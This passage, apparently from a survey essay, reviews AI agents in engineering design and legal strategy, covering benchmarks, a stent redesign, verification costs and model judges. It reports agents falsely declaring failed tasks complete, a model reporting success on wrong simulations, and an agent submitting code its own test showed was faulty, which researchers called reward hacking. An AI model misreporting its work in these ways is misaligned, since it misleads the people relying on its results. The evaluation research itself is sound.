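|---|---|
| Code limits used in the search | 91% |
| Wind simulated over time | 70% |
| Recorded earthquake motion | 61% |
| Rule on beam proportions | 46% |
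| All of these | 36% |

The rule on beam proportions requires the clear distance between columns to be at least four times the depth of the beam. For beams 1.2 metres deep, the minimum is 4.8 metres. If the columns stand 6 metres apart, measured from centre to centre, columns 1 metre wide leave a gap of 5 metres and meet the rule, but columns 1.5 metres wide leave 4.5 metres and break it. The search often made columns thicker to meet the strength and stiffness limits, and its score did not penalise breaking this rule.

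Checking the rule takes only a little arithmetic. When Jiang and colleagues built it into the search, the share of designs that met the code limits fell from 91% to 62%, but the share that passed every check rose from 36% to 45%. The buildings also used 10% less concrete. The wind and earthquake checks used the same physical model as the search, so an error in that model could have affected both.

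### Results across engineering fields

Three benchmarks from 2026 test AI systems on a wider range of engineering work. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) has 47 tasks in fields that include robot control, optics and structural design. Each task starts from a working solution, which the AI tries to improve within a fixed number of attempts. An evaluator first checks hard constraints, then gives a score. In one task, the AI designs a charging schedule for a lithium-ion battery. A simulator rejects schedules that break limits on voltage, temperature or damage to the cell, and gives better scores to those that charge the battery faster. The AI cannot edit the evaluator or report its own score.

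GPT-5.4 had the most consistent results of the eight models tested, though the benchmark was difficult for all of them. Improvements became rarer as attempts continued, and their frequency at attempt n was roughly proportional to 1/n. At that rate, going from 10 attempts to 100 yields about as many improvements as going from 1 to 10. Improvements also became smaller, with the fifth roughly a fifth the size of the first. Several of the tasks involve managing stock, including one with supply disruptions, so a program can score even a supply plan once somebody has assumed how often deliveries fail.

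In *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the AI has to build the simulation. In each of 101 tasks, it receives a written description of a system, such as a tilting-rotor aircraft, and builds a model of it in Simulink, a widely used program for simulating machines and their controls. The evaluator checks that the model exists, runs, and has the required parts and connections. It then scores six qualities, including accuracy, robustness and recovery from disturbances, and combines the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which one low score pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, four equally weighted scores of 100, 100, 100 and 20 have an ordinary average of 80 but a geometric mean of 67.

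The best system, Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code, scored 42.9 out of 100, while the reference models averaged 96. About 86% of the system's models ran and 77% passed all three initial checks, so many models that ran properly were still poor simulations. Seven of the 39 models that closely resembled a reference model scored zero. In a sample of 30 models, the evaluator's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the ratings of two engineers, which is good evidence that its scores track expert opinion for this kind of work.

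*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can operate professional engineering software. The benchmark has 1,301 tasks in 26 applications, and programs check the files the agent produces. On most tasks the agent must meet every criterion to score at all, but design-optimisation tasks give partial scores to designs that satisfy the constraints. Seven models attempted a sample of 306 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 44.7 out of 100, and no model scored above 12.5 on the 16 manufacturing tasks. On design optimisation, 73% of runs scored zero.

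Moving work between programs was especially hard. Only 6 of 168 runs succeeded when the agent had to use several applications in a prescribed order. In one failure, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into another program. Four of these tasks also had a version in which the agent could choose its own software and only the final design counted. The agent succeeded in 13 of 28 runs of that version and in none of 28 runs of the prescribed version. Some low scores therefore reflect trouble with software more than an inability to design.

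Agents also stopped too early. In 87% of its failures, GPT-5.6 Sol declared the task complete. One agent cut a channel into the wrong face of a part. Another gave a mounting hole a role that didn't match the original circuit board, yet reported that it had met every requirement. The benchmark's checks detected such mistakes only after the agent had finished.

### Redesigning a stent with fifteen simulations

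Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, gave a harder design problem with a much slower simulation to GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model that none of the three benchmarks tested. The part was a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a narrowed vessel open. A balloon expands the stent in place, which strains the metal most at the bends, called crowns. Magnesium dissolves in the body over time, but it tolerates less stretching than the metals in permanent stents, so reducing this strain matters.

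The design file had about 1,650 adjustable values, from the width of all the struts to small bumps on the edges of single crowns. The score was the 90th percentile of the strain in the 60 crowns, and lower was better. The new stent also had to open as wide as the original, shorten no more as it expanded and use no more metal, within small tolerances. Each simulation took about two hours, and the limit was fifteen, including one for the original design. Some standard optimisers start by testing a change to each value separately, which here would take over 1,650 simulations, or about 138 days if they ran one at a time.

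In each round, GPT-6 Astra proposed up to three designs and predicted their results. Other programs built each design, simulated it and returned the strain in every crown. The model could also write its own code to study the full results.

The first round tried three ideas. Longer straight sections between the crowns cut the strain score by 15%, but the stent no longer opened wide enough. Wider crown tips with shorter straight sections made the score worse. Reshaping the edges of every crown cut the score by 24%. Later rounds refined the third idea and combined it with longer straight sections, and the thirteenth design scored 32% below the original while meeting all the limits. The run took 35 hours and cost $19 in model fees. Rebuilding and resimulating nearly identical designs changed the score by at most 2%, so the gain is far too large to be noise. However, the finished system was run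 only once, and its results could vary.

GPT-6 Astra effectively searched far fewer than 1,650 independent values. Most of its designs repeated two or three crown shapes around the stent, so 27 to 40 numbers were enough to describe one. Choosing this simpler structure was a large part of the work, and a person usually has to do it before a standard optimiser can start. On a separate problem with only four values, a standard optimiser was competitive with most of the language models.

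The detailed results also mattered. When Starostina and colleagues replayed part of the run with the strain figures shuffled between similar crowns, GPT-6 Astra mostly predicted high strain where the false figures put it, and its later corrections no longer targeted the crowns with the highest actual strain. Fresh guesses had worked well on most of Stechly and colleagues' puzzles, but they would have had little chance here, with fourteen attempts and more than a thousand values.

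For comparison, the researchers ran Tosca, a conventional industrial program that moves points on the surface of a part to reduce its peak stress. It also had fifteen simulations, but it improved the strain score only in the first three, by 10%. Tosca overoptimised its target stress, which kept falling, to 39% below the start, while strain built up in areas that the program could not reshape and did not include in its target.

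The comparison favours GPT-6 Astra in some ways, because it could read the actual score and limits while Tosca worked towards a substitute. Starostina and colleagues tried two set-ups closer to the real score, without success, but they say an expert might well get better results. Tosca also did better when it started from a quick redesign by GPT-6 Astra, reaching a final strain score 20% below the original's.

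### Checking the stent in a second model

The two-hour simulation leaves out crimping, the step that squeezes the stent onto the balloon before use. It also leaves out damage that builds up in the metal. A separate model includes both, but it took 17 hours to simulate the original stent and 39 hours to simulate a redesign. The researchers used it to check one of GPT-6 Astra's earlier designs, which had scored 25% better than the original in the two-hour simulation.

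In the fuller model, the redesign's 90th-percentile crown strain was 14% lower than the original's, and its most damaged spot had 63% less damage at full expansion. But the redesign needed about 16% more force to crimp, and some neighbouring crowns touched when it was fully crimped. A larger share of its metal also passed the damage threshold, 8.6% compared with 7.0%.

Some shrinkage in the estimated gain is normal after a search, because of the optimiser's curse, but the drop from 25% to 14% does not measure it. The fuller model used a different magnesium alloy and included strain from crimping, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. They also come from a single design, and the final design, with the 32% gain, was not checked with the fuller model. All of these results come from simulation and do not show how the stent would behave in a patient.

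A person also wrote the simulation set-up, including the loads, supports, material and limits. These choices can change what a search finds. In early tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes made the stent longer, which lowered its percentage shortening without really improving the design, so the researchers set the limit on shortening in millimetres instead. They also had six language models write their own set-ups for a simple bar with a known best design. Five of the six usually succeeded. The weakest accepted simulations that ran without errors but measured the wrong quantity, and it still reported success.

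### Cheap checks first

Running all fifteen stent simulations in the fuller model would have taken between 11 and 24 days, at 17 to 39 hours each. The usual solution is to screen many designs with a quick check and run the slow check only on the promising ones. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) works out when a slow check is worthwhile.

Let c be the cost of producing one candidate and scoring it cheaply, v the cost of the costly check, and h the chance that a candidate with a given cheap score will pass that check. To find one passing candidate at the lowest expected cost, the system should check every candidate whose h is above a threshold τ, where

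v × average of max(h − τ, 0) = c × τ

The lowest expected time to find a design that passes is then v/τ. Suppose producing a design and running the quick simulation takes six minutes in total, and the slow simulation takes 20 hours. One design in five scores well on the quick simulation and has a 50% chance of passing the slow one. The rest have a 5% chance. The threshold τ is about 49%, so the engineer should run the slow simulation only on designs that score well on the quick one. This takes about 41 hours on average, compared with about 144 hours if the engineer runs the slow simulation on every design.

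In practice, the engineer doesn't know these chances in advance. Dughmi and colleagues therefore propose a method that starts with a few candidates and checks those that score best on a quick test. If none passes, it draws a larger batch and checks more of them, so it uses less computation on easy problems than on hard ones. They prove that its expected computation is at most 154 times the lowest possible, but this bound is too loose to be very informative about ordinary use. In their experiments, on problems that the language model could solve at least occasionally, the best fixed policy that solved them all used 2.9 times as much computation as their method for competition maths and 5.5 times as much for programming.

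The paper does not test the method on engineering, where one of its assumptions may fail. The proof requires that a higher score in the quick simulation never makes a candidate less likely to pass the slower check. A design that exploits a gap in the quick simulation violates this assumption, because it can get the best score of all and then fail the check. Adding simple rules to the first stage also helps, as the beam-proportion rule did for the buildings. The method stops at the first design that passes, whereas an engineer may want the best one available.

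### The loss of Sleipner A

An analysis that takes a lot of computing can also be wrong. Sleipner A was a Norwegian gas platform with a concrete base made of tall hollow cells. In August 1991, its builders were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a cell wall failed. Water came in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke apart. The loss was about $700 million.

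SINTEF, the Norwegian research organisation that investigated, traced the failure to the finite-element analysis and to poorly anchored steel reinforcement. The designers had used an established program, but their mesh represented the joints between the cells so badly that the analysis underestimated the shear stress there by 47%. With an error that large, a wall with a calculated safety factor of 1.5 has a real one of about 0.8 and will break. A more careful analysis after the accident predicted failure at a depth of 62 metres, close to the actual 65 metres.

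Engineers would call this a failure to verify the simulation, since the physics was well understood and a better analysis gave nearly the right answer. Testing the program on standard problems, as Luo and colleagues did with their solver, might not have revealed the error, because it came from the mesh for this structure. An automated search for the lightest base would have weakened the design further by thinning the walls wherever the analysis underestimated the stress.

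Engineers usually test for this kind of error by repeating the analysis with a finer mesh and seeing whether the stresses change. Halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions gives eight times as many, so a two-hour simulation would take at least 16 hours if the time grew at least in proportion to the number of blocks. An engineer can wait that long for a few final designs, but rarely for every candidate in a search.

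## Legal strategy: why a case cannot be run in advance

A lawyer who doubts her forecast of a trial has no equations to solve more accurately, unlike an engineer, who can repeat a doubtful stress calculation with a finer mesh.

Suppose a customer sues a small software company for $2 million, claiming the company delivered a system that never worked. The company's lawyer has three candidate plans: settle now, ask the judge to dismiss the claim early, or defend the case at trial. Each side pays its own legal fees, as is usual in the United States.

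| Plan | Fees | What happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle now | Almost none | The customer accepts $1 million | $1 million |
| Move to dismiss | $100,000 | 25% chance that the case ends; otherwise the company settles for $1.2 million | 0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = $1 million |
| Go to trial | $400,000 | 30% chance of losing and paying $2 million | 0.4 + 0.3 × 2 = $1 million |

The three plans cost the same on average, but the lawyer doesn't know that. To score them, she needs the lowest sum the customer would accept today, the chance that the judge will dismiss the claim, the sum the customer would accept if the judge refuses, the chance of losing at trial, the likely damages and the fees. She can estimate the fees fairly well. Most of the rest depends on other people's decisions, and small errors matter. If the real chance of losing at trial is 45% instead of 30%, the trial plan costs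 $1.3 million on average.

Suppose each of her three estimates has an independent error with a standard deviation of $300,000. Because of the optimiser's curse, the plan she picks will look about $250,000 cheaper than it is on average, so the company will budget about $750,000 and spend $1 million. If the customer has made a firm offer to settle for $1 million, that figure has no error, but the company will still reject it three times in four, because at least one of the other two estimates will usually be lower. Real errors are also partly shared, since a lawyer who misreads the contract will probably misjudge both the motion and the trial in the same direction.

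### Why the estimates are hard to improve

If a company settles a lawsuit, nobody learns whether the judge would have dismissed the claim. Records of past cases are a limited guide, because lawyers choose a strategy to suit each case. Suppose a firm's clients paid $600,000 on average when they went to trial and $1 million when they settled. Trial may be the better strategy, or the firm may have taken only its strongest defences to trial.

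Results also arrive late, and very few cases reach trial. Settlements are very common, but many forbid the parties to reveal the amount, so they leave little usable data. Even researchers who set out to collect results have trouble getting them. *Insightful or Wishful* (Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues, 2010) surveyed US lawyers about cases they expected to go to trial within 6 to 12 months. The researchers had to drop 39% of the cases because the courts postponed the trials beyond the end of the study. Of the 481 cases they could follow up, 59% settled, 31% went to trial and the rest ended in other ways, such as dismissal.

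The opponent and the judge also respond to each move. A motion to dismiss shows the customer's lawyer where the company thinks the claim is weak. In a US federal court, the customer's lawyer can usually amend the claim after reading the motion, so filing it may strengthen the case against the company. A chess opponent responds too, but a chess program can list every legal reply, and the opponent's goal is always to win. The software company's lawyer can't list every reply and doesn't know what documents the customer holds or how badly it needs the money.

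Clients can also weigh the same forecast differently. The trial in the example costs $400,000 if the company wins and $2.4 million if it loses. An insurer with thousands of such cases might care only about the average cost. A company with $2 million in the bank would have a 30% chance of going bankrupt. Its owner might pay extra to end the dispute before selling the business, or fight a weak case because fifty other customers have the same contract and a loss would set a precedent.

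Finally, the cases that reach judgment differ from the rest. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), by George Priest and Benjamin Klein, explains why. When a claim is clearly strong or clearly weak, both sides can see roughly what it is worth and tend to settle, so the disputes left for trial are mostly close ones. Suppose that out of 100 disputes, plaintiffs would certainly win 60, would certainly lose 20, and have an even chance in the other 20. If only the close ones go to trial, plaintiffs win about half of the trials, although they would have won about 70 of the 100 disputes. Priest and Klein derived this 50% rate for cases in which both sides have equal stakes. Real win rates vary a lot between types of case, so 50% is a poor general forecast. Even so, a scorer trained on judgments would learn from an unusual sample of disputes, and the software company may not know whether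 its own dispute belongs in that sample.

### How well lawyers predict their own cases

Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues asked each lawyer to pick a case, state the minimum result that would count as a win, and estimate the probability of achieving it. The average forecast was 64%, and the lawyers met their goals 57% of the time.

The errors were largest at the extremes. Lawyers who gave themselves a chance of 45% or less forecast 27% on average but succeeded 48% of the time. Those who were 86–100% confident succeeded only 70% of the time, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. The forecasts contained some information, but much less than the lawyers thought. Noisy estimates produce this sort of pattern, in which the highest are too high and the lowest too low. This is a problem for search because it picks the plans with the highest estimates.

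Lawyers with more than ten years in practice overestimated their success by as much as those with less. They expected to succeed 63% of the time and did so 55% of the time, while the less experienced lawyers expected 65% and achieved 57%. Asking lawyers, before they gave a forecast, to list reasons why they might fail did not change their average confidence.

Poor feedback may be part of the explanation. When the researchers later asked the lawyers whether they had met their goals, 66% said yes, but comparing the results with the original goals showed that only 57% had. Two-thirds of the lawyers who had missed their goals were still pleased with the outcome. A model trained on lawyers' own reports of success would therefore learn from inflated results.

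Taking a side can also distort a forecast. In experiments in the 1990s, George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues randomly assigned students to represent one party in a dispute. The students tended to overestimate the strength of their own side's case, which made them less likely to settle.

### Predicting judgments with software

Statistical models have predicted some court decisions fairly well. Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman (2017) built one that correctly predicted 70% of US Supreme Court outcomes between 1816 and 2015, using only information available before each decision. But the court tends to reverse the decisions it reviews, so a simple rule based on such tendencies can also predict many outcomes. Over the last century of the data, the model beat such a rule by nearly 5%.

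Language models can read the facts of a case directly. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked several models to predict the sentences in 200 Chinese criminal cases. A prediction counted as correct if it fell within the same statutory sentencing range as the real sentence. DeepSeek-V3 and the much older GPT-3.5 both scored 85%, and the small Llama-3-8B scored 84.5%. The scores were this close because the ranges are wide, even though GPT-3.5's average error in sentence length was more than twice DeepSeek's. For theft in China, the lowest range runs up to three years, so a prediction of six months counts as correct even if the real sentence was two and a half years, a difference that a defence lawyer may spend the whole trial arguing over.

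Results like these are also vulnerable to *leakage*, in which the model has access to the answer or clues about it. Zhang and colleagues checked that none of the 200 cases were in the case database their system searched. But the cases come from a published collection, so the models may have read the judgments during training. The researchers also extracted the indictment and evidence from the case documents. If a court writes its summary of the evidence after reaching a decision, the summary may emphasise whatever supported that decision. A clean test would use cases decided after the model's training data ends and give the model only documents written before the decision.

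### Predicting a result and ranking strategies

Even a clean test of prediction would not show that a model can choose a strategy. Suppose a model correctly predicts that companies lose 30% of trials like the one in the example. That figure averages over all the ways their lawyers ran the defence. Perhaps companies whose lawyers called an independent expert would lose 20% of the time, and the rest would lose 40%. A model that reads only the facts of the dispute would be right on average while predicting 30% for both strategies.

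Adding the strategy to the model's inputs doesn't fully solve this. If lawyers mostly pay for experts when a case is going badly, the records may show more losses with experts than without them, even though experts help. To rank the plans, the model has to predict what the result would be if the same lawyer did something different in the same case, and no court record contains that result.

The Supreme Court model's inputs described the case, the lower court and the justices' past behaviour, but not the arguments in the briefs. It would therefore make the same prediction however good or bad a brief was, so its predictions can't be used to choose between arguments.

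### Simulated courts

One way to include the arguments is to have language models act out the trial. Zhang and colleagues built SimCourt, which simulates a Chinese criminal trial with five roles: judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and stenographer. Before the trial, the models playing the first four roles read the case material, look up relevant laws and similar cases, and write a strategy. The trial then has five stages:

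1. The judge opens the hearing, checks identities and explains the defendant's rights.
2. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer question the defendant.
3. Each side presents its evidence, and the other side challenges it.
4. The two sides debate the charge, the law and the sentence.
5. The defendant makes a final statement, and the judge writes a judgment.

After each stage, the models revise their strategies and summarise what has happened so far. The judgment sets a prison term and any probation or fine. Zhang and colleagues compared these judgments with the real sentences in the same 200 cases, and also tested the system without the simulated hearing.

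| Measure | With the hearing | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prison term in the right range | 88% | 87% |
| Average error in the prison term | 35% | 41% |
| Right about probation | 73% | 50.5% |
| Right about a fine | 83.5% | 68% |

The hearing barely changed the hit rate, with a difference of two cases. It helped much more with probation, where the system got 45 more cases right. Acting out the arguments seems to help the model reach a more realistic judgment. But every comparison is with the sentence the court imposed after hearing the real lawyer's strategy. Testing whether SimCourt can rank strategies would require changing the defence and finding out how the real court would have reacted.

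Zhang and colleagues also compared SimCourt with recordings of 20 real trials. Three legal experts read the transcripts without knowing which were simulated. Overall, they preferred the simulated defence lawyer in all 20 cases and the simulated judge in 19.

One of these cases involved a man who had brought an illegally held gun to the police. The prosecutor recommended ten months in prison in both the real and simulated versions. The real defence lawyer accepted the recommendation and asked for probation. The simulated lawyer argued for no more than six months, citing the man's surrender and a psychiatric report, and also suggested probation. The researchers considered the simulated defence better reasoned, and it seems to be. But a real judge might have given a shorter sentence, or might have been less willing to grant probation to a defendant who disputed the recommendation. The experts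 graded the quality of the transcript, so their preference can't show how a judge would have responded.

Civil cases are harder to simulate because a judgment can divide liability among several parties and award different sums for different losses. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 Chinese cases using three roles (judge, plaintiff and defendant) and a similar five-stage procedure. A language model then compared each simulated judgment with the real one on the conclusion, liable parties, sums, legal basis and handling of multiple claims.

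With Kimi-K2.5 as the judge, the simulation scored 5.19, compared with 5.11 when the same model wrote a judgment directly from the facts. The gains were larger with two other models, about a third of a point each. Kimi-K2.5 also did the scoring, so the scores may be biased towards judgments written in its own style.

Chen and colleagues then changed one condition at a time on 30 of the cases, starting from a score of 5.47:

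| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 |
| Different order of evidence | 5.09 |
| Impatient judge | 4.66 |
| No facts established by the real court | 4.95 |

These scores measure agreement with the real judgment, so the first row does not mean that a stronger plaintiff won more money. The table does show that the simulated judgments change with how the parties argue and the order in which they present the evidence. Chen and colleagues treat such changes as evidence that the simulation is reliable, because the changes are systematic and fit earlier research on courts. However, a simulated judge could be sensitive to the order of evidence and still favour the wrong order. The last row shows a more basic problem for planning. The simulated judge normally receives the facts that the real court established, which a lawyer choosing a strategy doesn't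 have yet.

The choice of model can also matter greatly when a simulation has to predict people's behaviour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, created 10,000 simulated people and asked language models what each would do in situations that might lead to crime. In one developed country, the real assault rate was 0.26%. The simulated people chose assault 0.25% of the time with Qwen2.5-72B and 12% of the time with Llama 3.3 70B. A lawyer simulating a settlement negotiation could similarly get very different opponents from two models, and she would have no real rate to check them against.

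### What rehearsal can do

Lawyers have long rehearsed arguments in front of colleagues to find weak points while there is still time to fix them. They don't expect the colleagues to predict the verdict. A simulated court can help in the same way, even if its judgments are unreliable.

Suppose the software company plans to rely on a contract clause that limits damages to $500,000. In a rehearsal, the simulated customer argues that the limit doesn't apply to deliberate breaches, and that an internal email suggests the company knew the system was faulty. The lawyer can check both points against the contract and the email in a few minutes, so she loses very little if the simulation has made up the exception.

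In this use, the model generates objections and the documents help the lawyer test them. Searching widely is much safer here than when the model also scores the strategies, because the lawyer can discard most false objections quickly. SimCourt's results are encouraging, since the experts preferred how the simulated defence lawyer challenged the evidence in all 20 trials. Other systems look for problems with the rules themselves. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one, LegalSim, which searches for strategies that follow the procedural rules but cause harm.

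However, a rehearsal that turns up no serious objection is only weak evidence that the argument is sound. The simulated opponent may miss the same point the lawyer missed, and it can't use a document that only the real opponent has.

### The parts of legal work that can be checked

Much of a lawyer's work can be checked without predicting what a court will do:

| What to check | How to check it | What remains uncertain |
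|---|---|---|
| A cited case or statute exists and is still in force | Look it up in a legal database | Whether it applies to the facts |
| A quotation is accurate | Compare it with the source | Whether the passage supports the argument |
| A filing meets its deadline | Count the days under the court's rules | Whether the judge would grant an extension |
| The claim names the right court and parties | Apply the rules on jurisdiction and on who may sue | Disputed facts, such as where the parties made the contract |
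| A document has the required sections | Compare it with the court's template | Whether the content is persuasive |
| The damages add up | Repeat the arithmetic | Whether the court will accept the assumptions |

These checks suit search because a program can apply many of them to any number of drafts. A system could write fifty motions to dismiss and throw out every one that cites a nonexistent case. But all three of the software company's plans could pass every check in the table, and the lawyer would still have to choose between them.

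*LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds such checks into a legal research system for Chinese law. Whenever the model looks something up, the system starts a separate checking step. This step can compare a cited provision with the official text in a database of 55,347 provisions, assess whether the provision fits the facts, and check the procedure or the format of a document. The text comparison is close to exact, but the assessment of fit is another judgement by the same language model, with a different prompt.

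An example from the paper shows why both are needed. A man discovers that he is not a child's father and asks whether he can reclaim the child support he paid. A model working alone correctly answered yes, but based this on Article 985 of the Civil Code. According to Yang and colleagues, the correct basis is Article 122. Article 985 is real, so a check that it exists would not catch the error.

LawThinker was tested on simulated legal tasks, with Qwen3-32B as the underlying model. The table compares its scores, out of 100, with those of Qwen3-32B alone and of Search-o1, which had the same search tools but no separate checking step.

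| Task | Model alone | Search-o1 | LawThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence document: format | 30.8 | 42.7 | 81.4 |
| Defence document: content | 51.0 | 54.9 | 60.3 |
| Criminal trial: correct charge | 69.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| Civil trial: procedure followed | 42.5 | 40.6 | 50.3 |
| Civil trial: judgment | 16.7 | 20.5 | 28.5 |
| Civil trial: statutes cited | 17.3 | 21.2 | 23.2 |

The format of defence documents improved by far the most, and there a program or a careful reader can compare the draft with a template. The score for civil judgments also rose but remained very low. For criminal charges, LawThinker did no better than Search-o1, so the gain there probably came from looking up the law. The low score for civil statutes also shows a limit of checking citations, since a database can confirm every statute in a draft without revealing that the most important one is missing.

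*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 850 questions based on real Chinese legal work. Some questions give the model a client's rambling account, with missing facts, wrong legal terms and unreasonable demands. Legal experts wrote about 12,500 specific criteria, which a model judge used to grade the answers. The judge's scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.81 for case analysis and 0.72 for drafting.

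The best of the 24 models, GPT-5.2, earned 69.7% of the available points. Newer models may do better. Citing statutes was the weakest part of case analysis, and no model earned more than 54% of the points for it. Several models cited old or repealed versions, which a database lookup would catch.

Models also tended to do what the client asked without checking whether it was possible. Some, particularly those from DeepSeek and Kimi, drafted claims for clients who had no right to sue, or addressed claims to the wrong court. A court could dismiss such a claim even if the rest of it was well written, but a grader that simply adds up points may still give it a good score. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this type of error by reducing the credit for a criterion when another criterion it depends on is not met.

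## Choosing among plans without ground truth: votes, model judges and rubrics

When several legal strategies pass every routine check, a lawyer still has to pick one. An AI system that writes fifty strategies has the same problem on a larger scale. It can submit the most common answer, have other models judge the candidates, or grade them against a written rubric. It can also train the generator on practice problems whose answers can be checked, or wait for real outcomes and use them to correct the scorer.

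To compare these methods, suppose the software company's lawyer receives a memo whose plan has a hidden flaw. The memo recommends going to trial because a clause in the contract limits damages to $500,000. It quotes the clause correctly but doesn't mention that the two companies later signed an amendment removing the limit.

### Majority voting

Majority voting selects the answer that appears most often, so it works only if a program can identify matching answers and the correct answer is the most common one.

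In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting on four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions. A single answer from Llama 3.3 70B was correct 68.4% of the time on average, and a majority vote over 100 answers was correct 72.2% of the time. At least one of the 100 answers was correct for 91.9% of the questions, so the vote missed most of the possible gain.

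Candidate programs rarely have identical text, but a system can run them on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs. This requires test inputs but not the correct outputs. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, this kind of vote did well when the correct programs formed the largest group and much worse when they formed the second largest. When their group ranked third or lower, the vote could not select them.

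Legal strategies are much harder to match, so somebody has to choose how to group them, and that choice can decide the vote. Suppose four of ten memos recommend settling, three recommend a motion to dismiss and three recommend trial. Settlement wins if the system counts these as three different answers. But if it groups the memos by whether the company should fight the claim, fighting wins by six to four. If it treats settlements at different sums as different answers, each sum may get only one vote and lose to both the motion to dismiss and trial.

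Voting also won't reveal the missing amendment. If the model wrote all ten memos from the original contract alone, any memo that discusses damages will assume the limit still applies.

### Judges that read the candidates

A model judge takes a task and one or more candidate plans and returns a score or a preference. Using one assumes that a careful reader can tell good plans from bad ones by the text alone.

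Most judges give a whole number, such as 4 out of 5, which causes many ties. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found ties in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that an agent carries out at a computer's command line. Their remedy uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to each possible score before it writes one:

score = sum over all possible scores of (probability × score)

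Suppose the judge assigns one candidate a 55% chance of scoring 4 and a 45% chance of scoring 5, while for another the chances are 70% and 30%. An ordinary judge, which reports only the most likely score, gives both a 4, but their average scores are 4.45 and 4.3. Kwok and colleagues also use a 20-point scale, repeat each judgement several times, and average over three criteria: whether the run met the requirements, whether its output had the right form, and whether its logs were free of errors.

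In one example, two runs both sped up a database query, but only one checked on the original database that the results were unchanged. Over 100 judgements, an ordinary five-point judge preferred the better run 12 times and returned a tie 88 times. The averaged score on a 20-point scale ranked the better run higher 77 times. Breaking the ordinary judge's ties with a coin flip would have given about 56 correct choices, so the probabilities do contain extra information. However, the averaged score ranked the worse run higher the other 23 times, while the ordinary judge never preferred the worse run.

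Comparing every pair of candidates soon takes too many judgements, since 20 candidates form 190 pairs. The system therefore arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares each one with its two neighbours. Each candidate appears first in one comparison and second in the other, because models can favour one position. The system then compares the leaders with every other candidate. With three leaders, the whole process takes 74 comparisons.

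The gains were fairly small. On Terminal-Bench V2, GPT-5.5 succeeded 83.1% of the time with one attempt. Choosing among five attempts raised this to 86.5%, and a perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so the method captured 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the method chose among fixes by three models and reached 78.2%, only 1.4 points more than the best of the three scored alone (76.8%).

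Finer scores don't help with the missing amendment, because the judge has the same memo as everyone else and nothing in the memo suggests a problem.

### Judges that gather evidence

In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge should test a candidate's work instead of only reading about it. They applied the earlier method to 180 runs from 36 tasks in a later version of Terminal-Bench, choosing tasks where some runs had passed and others had failed. Of the 180 scores, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55. On 14 of the tasks, the two highest scores were less than 0.02 apart.

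This crowding may look worse than it is. Some of it probably comes from the earlier method's formula for turning two scores into a preference, which can only give values between 0.27 and 0.73, and a ranking needs only the right order. Sun and colleagues also used a judge whose probabilities were not available, so they had to work from written scores. Their stronger objection is that a judge that only reads the record of a run cannot check anything the agent left out of it.

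Their system has several language models with separate jobs:

1. One model lists the claims that a run makes about its work.
2. Another writes down what the task requires. It works from the task description and basic information about the starting files, so the run cannot redefine its own goal. A critic then looks for requirements that are missing or too strict.
3. Other models choose a test for each requirement, run it on the files the agent left behind, and review the evidence.
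4. An ordinary program combines the results into one of five verdicts: verified, supported, partial, unverified or refuted. A test that crashes never counts in a run's favour.

The system picks the run with the best verdict. It succeeded on 30 of the 36 tasks. The earlier method succeeded on 24 with the same model, and on about 28 in its best reported result. The scoring is generous, because a tie counts as a success if any of the tied runs passed. If only one of two tied runs passed, a user given one of them at random would get the passing run half the time.

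In two of the six failures, the system verified a wrong run because its tests relied on data that the run had produced. In two others, it rejected the only correct run because it read an instruction too literally. One of these runs had imported a standard Python module that the task did not list. In the last two, the system could not run the decisive tests.

The system also found a mistake that the benchmark had missed. One task asked for a fast program to find the largest eigenvalue of a matrix and its eigenvector. The benchmark tested correctness on only one random matrix of each size, and the program passed. The agent judge tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program's shortcut for 2-by-2 matrices returned a wrong eigenvector. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. That seems a strong term for a rounding error on a matrix with entries as large as 10^23, though the agent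 that wrote the program submitted it after its own stress test had shown a similar failure.

Such checks take time. Producing a run took about three minutes and cost two cents, whereas checking one took tens of minutes.

In the legal example, an agent judge could open the contract folder and find the amendment. If only the customer has a copy, the correct verdict is "unverified". The judge also cannot test whether a strategy would win, so two memos with accurate facts might well tie.

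### Combining weak judges

Weaver, developed by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, combines up to 33 model judges and reward models. It uses their verdicts on each candidate to estimate the probability that the candidate is correct. More accurate judges should count for more. Measuring a judge's accuracy normally requires known answers, but Weaver estimates it mainly from how often the judges agree.

A simplified case shows how this works. Suppose each judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong candidates. If two judges have accuracies a and b and make independent errors, they agree with probability

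ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

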